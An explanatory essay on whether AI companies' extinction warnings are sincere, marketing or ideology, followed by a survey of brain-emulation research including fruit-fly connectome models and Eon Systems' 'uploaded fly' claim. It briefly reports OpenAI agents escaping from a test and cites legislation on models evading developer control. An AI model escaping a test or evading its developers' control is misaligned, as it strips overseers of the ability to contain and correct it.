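A company that warns that its product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom are spreading the same hype. The science writer Philip Ball agrees in Prospect that both groups "ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". Townhall's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026) quotes Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, asking "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?"

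Critics also say the companies want to shape the law, but they disagree about how. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* mentions the suspicion that warnings invite regulation that would favour the leading companies. O'Sullivan thinks executives are casting themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and "minimal regulation". If strict and lax rules would both confirm the charge, it is hard to test without looking at what the companies have asked for.

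The ideological charge has some historical basis, since Bostrom was a transhumanist first and MIRI's founders originally wanted to speed up smarter-than-human AI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven related ideologies, beginning with transhumanism, and trace those to twentieth-century eugenics. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes a Silicon Valley ideology of technological salvation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport borrows Becker's term and suggests that AI executives see themselves as prophets of a machine god that will heal or destroy the world.

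Anthropic has given these critics some material. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reprints an Axios story, describes an old company slide that presented a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he had always opposed handing government over to AI. He has himself accused people more worried than he is of thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this an ad hominem attack.

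The commercial and ideological charges are hard to combine, because an advertiser doesn't have to believe the advertisement, while a believer may keep warning people even when it loses money. Newport says the companies are acting "outside market interest", because they could stop developing their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. That is doubtful, since customers want agents that can work alone for days, but if he is right, greed explains very little. Ball tries to reconcile the two charges. He thinks the technology industry promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". If so, they are sincere, and a critic has to show that they are wrong.

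### September 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* later put the number at roughly 1,400.

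On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt.

Two of Anthropic's senior researchers agreed in public. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that employees were generally more concerned the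 more senior they were.

Coxon's claim was mainly about what AI developers believe, and the replies are good evidence that he was right about at least some of them. Hubinger's claim was about what AI will do, and it could be false even though he believes it.

Pachocki called for extreme caution. Paul Christiano, who used to head AI safety at a US government centre and was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, wrote that most people could die if companies built superintelligence without better alignment. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warning on 10 September as a "doom loop" and said the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with government could reduce the dangers.

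Newport had responded on 9 September that the researchers were describing one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and few safety checks that runs for days without supervision, and that companies could simply stop building it. Ball complained that journalists had barely questioned where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make a technology know best. He also pointed out that the claims were not new.

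On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists its three steps:

1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed the proposal. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*

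### Origins, incentives and testimony

A belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Someone who sells smoke alarms may be right that a house is a fire risk, and the homeowner can check by inspecting the wiring. Likewise, people don't need to know the motives behind the argument that most goals give a machine some reason to gain power, because they can examine the argument itself.

Hubinger's post, by contrast, gave no calculation for his 10%, so outsiders who give the figure any weight are relying on his judgement and honesty, and his incentives matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers think AI may kill everyone and another 100 don't. If warnings are profitable, perhaps 60 of the believers and 40 of the others will issue one, so a warning is only 1.5 times as likely to come from a believer as from one of the others. If a warning costs the speaker a fortune, perhaps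 ten believers and one of the others will issue it, making it ten times as likely to come from a believer. Costly warnings are therefore better evidence of sincerity, although the believers could all be mistaken.

If the warnings were only marketing, employees should be reluctant to resign and give up shares to repeat them. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before they received any stock. Anthropic was then preparing a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, so leaving probably cost him a lot of money. His accusation is weaker than his posts suggest, however, because he also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors and that he was worried about what the pressure to win would do later.

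Townhall questions Coxon's motives because he had received scholarships from nonprofits whose donors oppose AI, and because the Wall Street Journal had an exclusive ready. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post sympathetic to Coxon, paddo (2026) says the newspaper's story appeared 18 minutes before Coxon's first post and regards this as an ordinary press embargo. The timing shows that Coxon wanted attention, but so would someone who sincerely feared extinction. The scholarships are more relevant, though they can't explain why Hubinger and Marks agreed with him.

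Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less by warning than Coxon did. But it would be strange advertising to tell customers and investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, responded by demanding that Anthropic's share sale wait for an investigation. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, called the executives' warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which contradicts Huang's view that fear sells.

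**Calls for a slowdown.** Money and ideology can each explain why executives would ask for a slowdown. The two accounts differ on whether executives would accept one that hurt their own companies, and the record on this is less favourable to them. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, while limits on progress would depend on other companies and governments. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, but Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November.

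In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but says that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. He argues that they would depend on the company if its investors paid them as much as its engineers earn, and would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth as much.

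Anthropic's rivals didn't give up much either. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, partly because of safety concerns. But his finance chief had already told staff that a sale could come as early as 2027, so the delay may have cost the company little. Musk sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

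A sincere executive might still behave this way. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. That belief is very convenient for an AI company, but if true, it would also be a reason to keep going. The calls for a slowdown are therefore only weak evidence for either account.

Turing, Good and Vinge were not selling AI products when they gave their warnings, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* a year before OpenAI was founded. The commercial account can't explain why these warnings arose, although it may explain why companies now repeat them. Ball goes back further, to *Frankenstein* (1818), Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity. For Ball, this long tradition explains why the public is so ready to believe the industry. The tradition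 fits the ideological account better than the commercial one.

Some of the warnings come from outside the AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, and on 9 September he told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, had issued his own warning in May. MIRI wants companies to stop building such systems, so its warnings are unlikely to be advertising for them. Outsiders can have incentives too, since charities need donations and authors sell books, but these differ from the AI companies' incentives.

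Sincerity explains most of the warnings better than money does, but it doesn't answer the charge of ideology. Many of Anthropic's founding staff sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and has worried about AI for years. People who already feared superintelligence were more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so we should expect an alignment team to be worried. If ten colleagues formed their views from the same books and conversations, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of ten people who reached the conclusion separately.

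Public agreement can also grow through cascades, in which people adopt a belief because they see others adopting it. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days, while a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg connects this partly to research on cascades. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

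But an ideology that grew out of transhumanism would not by itself lead us to expect a change of mind as large as MIRI's. The resemblance to prophecy is a reason to check the arguments carefully, especially the ones that believers find most comforting or exciting, but the arguments still need a reply.

### The rules Anthropic asked for

Draft legislation tests the commercial charge better than essays do, because it shows what a company would accept. In October, Politico obtained a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological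 weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

Even then the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge, and no other federal agency could intervene. AI companies could pay their own auditors as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* contrasts this with Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

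This looks more like O'Sullivan's version of the charge than an attempt to drive out small competitors with paperwork. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, supports the same reading. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* notes that the law covers only companies with highly capable models and is meant to spare smaller ones.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, one of the draft's defenders, called it "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than other leading AI companies had. He thought it was weaker than a rival bill in the House of Representatives, but that limiting the power to shut models down might be justified because a president who disliked a company could abuse it. Anthropic has grounds for that fear, because the Trump administration had already barred it from Pentagon contracts.

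Some of the harshest criticism came from people who take extinction seriously. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic's policy team of protecting the business at the expense of safety. He reports the company's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill left out some of what the company wanted, and he promised clearer language on the role of the states. Mowshowitz thinks the danger is real and that the company is lobbying for itself, and the two views are consistent. Evidence that Anthropic is self-interested is a reason to keep it from writing the rules, but it has little bearing on whether AI will take over.

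### Who profits from reassurance?

Huang has at least as much money at stake as Amodei. At the investor conference where he dismissed Coxon's warning, he defended his forecast that the world will spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030, much of it on chips like Nvidia's. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning* adds that he expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by 70% the following year. A slowdown would threaten both forecasts. He would probably have dismissed the warning whether or not it was true, so his dismissal is weak evidence against it.

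Huang later told CBS News that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0%, as HotNews.ro reports in *CEO-ul Nvidia respinge „scenariile apocaliptice exagerate” privind AI și face un apel*. The true figure for such a short period may well be small, but Huang's estimate is no more based on a calculation than Hubinger's 10%.

Michael had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months over its refusal to allow its AI in fully autonomous weapons. WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) quotes him saying that Amodei "has a God-complex". When Michael rejected Coxon's warning, he also told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company. LeCun runs a new AI company, AMI Labs, and thinks the warnings are bad for the industry. But he was dismissing fears of AI takeover long before he founded it, which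 counts in his favour just as early warnings count in favour of the people who gave them.

The most credible sceptics are those who would lose little if AI companies did badly. Newport, a university computer scientist, wants Congress to act against the companies whose predictions he disbelieves. Gary Marcus, another critic of the industry, takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Both have readers who expect scepticism, which gives them an incentive too, though a much smaller one than Nvidia's.

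### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

The distraction charge is easier to test than the other two, because it predicts that people who hear about extinction will worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks.

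The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Whatever they had read, participants were more concerned about the immediate harms than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the charge. However, reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and it is easy to tell a researcher that you are worried about two things at once.

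Legislators and charities do have to choose between priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, accepts the result for individuals but says it leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at some of these wider effects and finds the charge of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. However, attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without that competition.

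Anthropic's draft bill is one case where the choice of risks left out a present harm. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that fraud committed with AI would not be grounds for blocking a model, however many victims it had. The bill would still let states keep protecting children and would preserve their common law on liability, so it wouldn't leave present harms entirely to the companies.

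Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a deeper objection. They criticise longtermism, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. On this view, preventing a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people now, because trillions of future lives are at risk, and no amount of evidence about discrimination or surveillance could change that. They add that this is convenient for AI companies, because a risk of extinction doesn't threaten their profits. Either the AI stays under control and the profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. As a sign of where the money goes, they cite $336 million for AI safety research from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, though the figure doesn't show that the money would otherwise have been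 spent on addressing present harms.

The objection to longtermism is a good one against anyone whose case depends on trillions of future people, but Hubinger's warning doesn't depend on them. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone alive today within ten years amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, which even someone who cared nothing for future generations would have to treat as an emergency. However, the sceptics also doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an event with no precedent, and without the 10% figure the expected deaths can't be calculated.

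## How close is anyone to copying a brain into a computer?

The arguments about AI takeover have little bearing on mind uploading, which depends mostly on neuroscience. As of December 2026 nobody has emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. But researchers have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's whole brain, and a very simple model built from that map can predict some of the fly's behaviour.

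In 2008 Bostrom and a colleague at Oxford, Anders Sandberg, turned his earlier recipe for uploading into a technical plan, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, review the progress since then. They divide the work into three steps:

1. Map the brain's structure.
2. Record the brain's activity.
3. Build a model that runs on a computer.

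Mapping a brain destroys it. Researchers preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and then people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Most of the connections are synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another.

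Recording needs a living animal, so anyone who wants both kinds of data from the same brain has to record first. Electrodes can pick up every electrical pulse, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Researchers can also alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. They have filmed up to a million mouse neurons at once this way, but at only about two frames a second, which is too slow to show individual pulses.

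A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not how strongly a signal acts at each synapse, how a neuron responds to its inputs or how the connections change as the animal learns. Someone building a model has to get these details from recordings or guess them.

Zanichelli and colleagues follow the 2008 roadmap in calling a running model an emulation only if it matches what a brain does through the same internal causes. If it matches only what the brain does, they call it a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

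The definition of a brain emulation depends on a chosen level of detail, and nobody knows which level is enough. Simulating neurons and synapses might be enough, or an emulation might also need to include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the proteins at each synapse.

### From worms to people

The table, based on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, shows how far each step had got by late 2025.

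| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps, the first from 1986 | About half | Crawl in a zigzag towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished | About 80%, once a second | Hold a position in moving water |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Most of the brain, but without telling all the neurons apart | Predict which neurons matter for feeding and grooming |
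| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Reproduce some activity in part of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Hundreds | Roughly match brain scans, with guessed wiring |

The worm is some evidence against the view that a wiring map is nearly enough to copy a brain. Biologists have had the worm's wiring map for forty years, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to build a virtual worm since 2011. One of the best recent models, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail and can crawl towards food, but does little else.

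Part of the trouble is that the worm bends and twists as it crawls, which makes it hard to track each neuron under a microscope. A deeper problem emerged when researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the signal spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons, in an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. The signals often didn't travel as the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. This is strong evidence that the connectome alone doesn't determine what the worm's brain does. It may be weaker evidence about other animals, since the worm relies unusually heavily on such chemicals.

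One way around the problem is to ignore the brain's wiring and learn from its activity. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. More training data reduced the errors at a rate that implies predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then, the model would simulate the brain rather than copy it, because it would have learned patterns of activity without the connections that cause them.

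The main obstacle to copying a mouse brain has been the cost of mapping it. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) summarises a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million, and would produce about 500 petabytes of images. Proofreading the map would cost another $7–21 billion, more than 95% of the total, and the whole project could take 17 years. Proofreading is expensive because a mouse neuron has far more branches than a fly neuron. A person can take 40 hours or more to check one mouse neuron, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron.

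The largest human brain sample that anyone has scanned in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and came from a patient having epilepsy surgery. The scan takes up 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but the first release included only 104 that people had proofread. A scan of a whole human brain at the same resolution or slightly finer would take up more than two million petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 electron microscopes would need a decade to scan a whole brain.

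Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran up to about 119 times slower than a real brain. No map of a human brain's connections exists, so the researchers guessed them from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding nearly two million neurons on average. They then adjusted the model until it matched scans of brain activity fairly well. Because its connections are guesses, the model is still far from a copy of a particular brain.

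### Markram's ten years

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference that his team could build a human brain in ten years. Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was modelling pieces of rat brain on a supercomputer. In 2013 the European Union agreed to fund his much larger Human Brain Project for a decade. The next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management, and in 2015 the project removed Markram from its leadership. The project ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

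Blue Brain's largest recent model covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex and contains 4.2 million neurons. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many.

The project's main problem was missing data, which more computing power wouldn't have solved. With no connectome to copy, its software placed neurons in a virtual block of tissue and connected those whose branches came close together. It then deleted connections until their density looked right. Zanichelli and colleagues report the criticism that the resulting brain is only statistically realistic. They also point out that quite different settings of a model's neurons and synapses can produce the same overall activity, so a match with experiments doesn't show that the model works as a brain does.

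Markram's promise to build a human brain in ten years was hype, because a model of a small piece of rat cortex was very weak evidence that anyone could do it. His promise is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat computing power as the main obstacle, but a weaker reason to doubt projects that begin with a real wiring map.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, and colleagues used the connectome to build one of the first models of the fly's whole brain.

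Their model neurons are about as simple as they can be. Each has a voltage that rises when it receives signals that excite it and falls when it receives signals that inhibit it. Otherwise the voltage leaks back to a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The strength *w* of the signal it sends to another neuron is

w = W × s × n

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two, *s* is +1 if the sender excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is a single number for the entire brain. The connectome supplies *n*. Software predicts *s* from the microscope images. As Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, points out, every neuron also has the same threshold and the same timing, because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

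Shiu and colleagues therefore had only *W* left to fit. When a fly tastes sugar, a neuron called MN9 makes it extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. They chose *W* so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which other neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and what silencing or activating them would do. Of 164 predictions, 91% matched experiments on real flies.

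That's a remarkable result for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that the wiring contains a lot of information about what the brain does. But the predictions concern two well-studied circuits. The model has no body, learning or hormones, and its neurons stay silent until stimulated, unlike a living fly's. The 91% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If silencing most neurons makes no difference to feeding, a model that always predicted "no difference" would also score well.

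### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, released a video showing a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, alongside a flickering image of a fly's brain. The next day Michael Andregg, who runs the company, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that this was "a real uploaded animal". The announcement reached millions of people, and some of the press began to write about mind uploading.

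Eon had joined two things that already existed. The brain was Shiu's model, and the body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly that other researchers had built from scans of real anatomy. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay that draws on Eon's own technical explanation, describes how they worked together:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
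2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns it into an instruction such as "walk forward", "turn left", "groom" or "feed".
4. Ready-made controllers in the body carry out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model did not compute how to move the six legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into steps. Eon's model included none of these neurons. NeuroMechFly could already walk and groom, and its developers had shown it doing similar things without any connectome.

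That is why the video couldn't show what the brain model contributed. Suppose we replaced the whole connectome with a three-line script that made the body groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. The body would still move just as realistically, and the video would look much the same. The brain model may have been doing something more interesting than the script, but viewers couldn't tell that from the video.

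Andregg also wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu's model had already achieved that score without a body, and Andregg doesn't mention a separate test of the virtual fly. The figure seems to measure how well the model predicts the roles of neurons in feeding and grooming, not how closely the animal on the screen behaves like a fly.

Eon was fairly open about all this in its technical explanation, which called the display of the visual system "somewhat decorative" and said the work didn't prove that structure alone could reproduce everything a fly does. Even in the announcement, Andregg admitted that the fly couldn't form long-term memories and that Eon couldn't trace the neurons that move the muscles, because nobody had scanned that fly's body. Connecting a brain model to a body so that each affects the other was useful engineering. But the headline was still hype,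 despite the honest caveats, because it went well beyond the evidence.

Andregg later told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* has a good reply: by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, and so is any model that uses real anatomy. If "uploaded" covers all of these, readers can't tell from the word whether the animal in the computer can do what the original could.

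Similar demonstrations spread in September, after programmers obtained a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and people soon presented it as playing Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most didn't show a full loop from sensing to movement. The maker of one demonstration, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said the system was trained on a single song and failed on others because it hardly used what the fly saw.

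### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Researchers at the University of Washington answered Eon with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they used the connectome of the worm, which has no legs, to make a simulated fly walk. They kept the worm's network fixed, surrounded it with artificial neural networks, and trained those with reinforcement learning until the fly's legs moved like a real fly's.

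The fly walked well with a worm's network in the middle because the artificial networks had learned to turn whatever output the worm's network produced into steps. Convincing movement therefore can't by itself show that the network in the middle works like the animal's own brain.

The sphinx differs from Eon's fly because Eon borrowed controllers that already worked, whereas the Washington team trained new networks around the connectome. In a review that the journal eLife published with the paper, one reviewer noted that Eon had released no scientific paper or code, so the researchers had to choose their own task and design. The experiment is therefore better as a warning about a general approach to building models than as a direct test of what Eon did.

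The three reviewers thought the warning worthwhile, but they had several criticisms:

- The researchers suggested that a randomly connected network would have served as well as the worm's, but they didn't try one.
- Worms crawl in rhythmic waves and flies walk in rhythmic steps, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. In that case the result is less meaningless than it looks, and the trick might fail for something like finding a way by sight.
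- The paper made connectomes sound more complete than they are and said little about decades of attempts to model the worm.
- The researchers knew from the start that their model was nonsense. If they had used a fly's connectome instead, could they have found out from the results?

The last question matters most because it applies to Eon's fly. A fly's brain in a fly's body looks plausible, so nobody can dismiss it as they can the sphinx. The only way to find out what the connectome contributes is to change or remove it and see what happens.

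### Controls for an uploaded fly

Someone who claims that a connectome is controlling a virtual animal could make these comparisons:

- Shuffle the connectome, so that each neuron keeps its number of connections but has different partners.
- Replace the connectome with a random network, a simple source of rhythm or a short script.
- Replay the same movement commands with the senses switched off.
- Silence particular neurons and check whether the virtual animal loses the same abilities as a real one.
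- Put the animal in situations that nobody used to build or adjust the model.

If the simulated animal behaves just as well with a shuffled connectome, the real wiring isn't responsible for the behaviour. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran several of these controls in an October study, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a map of a female fly that has 172,433 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacks. They kept the settings of Shiu's model and did no training. Two fixed rules connected the network to a NeuroMechFly body. One set the activity of the sensory neurons based on smells and approaching objects, and the other moved the legs based on the activity of the leg neurons.

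The researchers put the virtual fly into nine arenas where walls separated it from a total of 32 odour sources. They repeated this 20 times and compared the results with those of several altered versions of the fly.

| Version | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Shuffled wiring | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
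| Leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

A short script could also steer a fly towards a smell, so the 95% isn't impressive on its own. The drop to 18% matters more because both versions had the same body and the same two rules, so the difference must come from the wiring. This is much better evidence than Eon's video that, as Andregg claims, the wiring itself holds a great deal of information.

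The model still isn't an emulation. The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already know from experiments, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven passed fully. One that didn't involves the giant fibre, a neuron that makes a real fly jump away from danger. In the model its signal didn't get through, because much of it crosses an electrical junction that the map leaves out. When the researchers added the junction by hand, the signal got through.

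The model's sense of smell was less accurate. An odour activates 5–10% of certain neurons in a real fly's mushroom body, but it activated 68% of them in the model, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. To get a realistic response, the researchers had to cut the output of one class of neurons to 15% of what the map implied. The software that predicts whether neurons excite or inhibit others had also mislabelled a cell that normally limits this activity. The virtual fly also turned away from the side whose legs received a stronger signal, whereas a real fly turns towards it. So the model reached the right places partly for the wrong reasons, which makes it a simulation by the 2008 roadmap's definition.

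The sugar test also raises a doubt about Shiu's one adjustable number. He had set it so that activating the sugar neurons 100 times a second made MN9 fire strongly. With the same settings and the second fly's map, MN9 did not respond at that rate and fired only weakly at 200 times a second. One reason may be that the second map contains fewer synapses, 35.7 million for the brain and nerve cord together. If so, a setting that works for one scan may have to be fitted again for the next, which would make it harder to run a copy of a brain from a scan alone.

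Reflexes may be easier to carry over than coordinated movement. *The cyborg fly* (2026), which connects fly connectomes to engineered bodies, finds that reflexes still work in a new body but coordination needs stand-ins.

### Falling costs

None of this shows that emulation is impossible, and mapping brains is getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost roughly $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that a billion dollars would pay for a mouse connectome if mapping cost $10 per neuron, or a human one if it cost one cent per neuron.

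But Schons estimates that proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron. That cost would have to fall about 100-fold for a mouse brain, and 100,000-fold for a human brain if human neurons cost about as much as mouse neurons. The 165-fold fall from $16,500 to $100 took almost forty years.

Mapping a mouse brain might go faster now because three recent methods reduce the need for proofreading or for electron microscopes. PATHFINDER, a Google program, was trained on thousands of checked neurons to recognise what a real one looks like, and Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7–21 billion would fall to about $90–260 million. Expansion microscopy soaks brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to as much as twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the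 synapses. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives neurons different combinations of proteins, which work like coloured barcodes and make the neurons easier to tell apart. Schons thinks these advances could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay Schons puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions.

There is also no known physical law against mapping a human brain. Preserved dead tissue doesn't move or decay, so researchers can take as long as they need. Computing power isn't the main difficulty. Schons estimates that the simplest useful model of a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics chips, and that moving data between them would slow the model down more than the calculations would.

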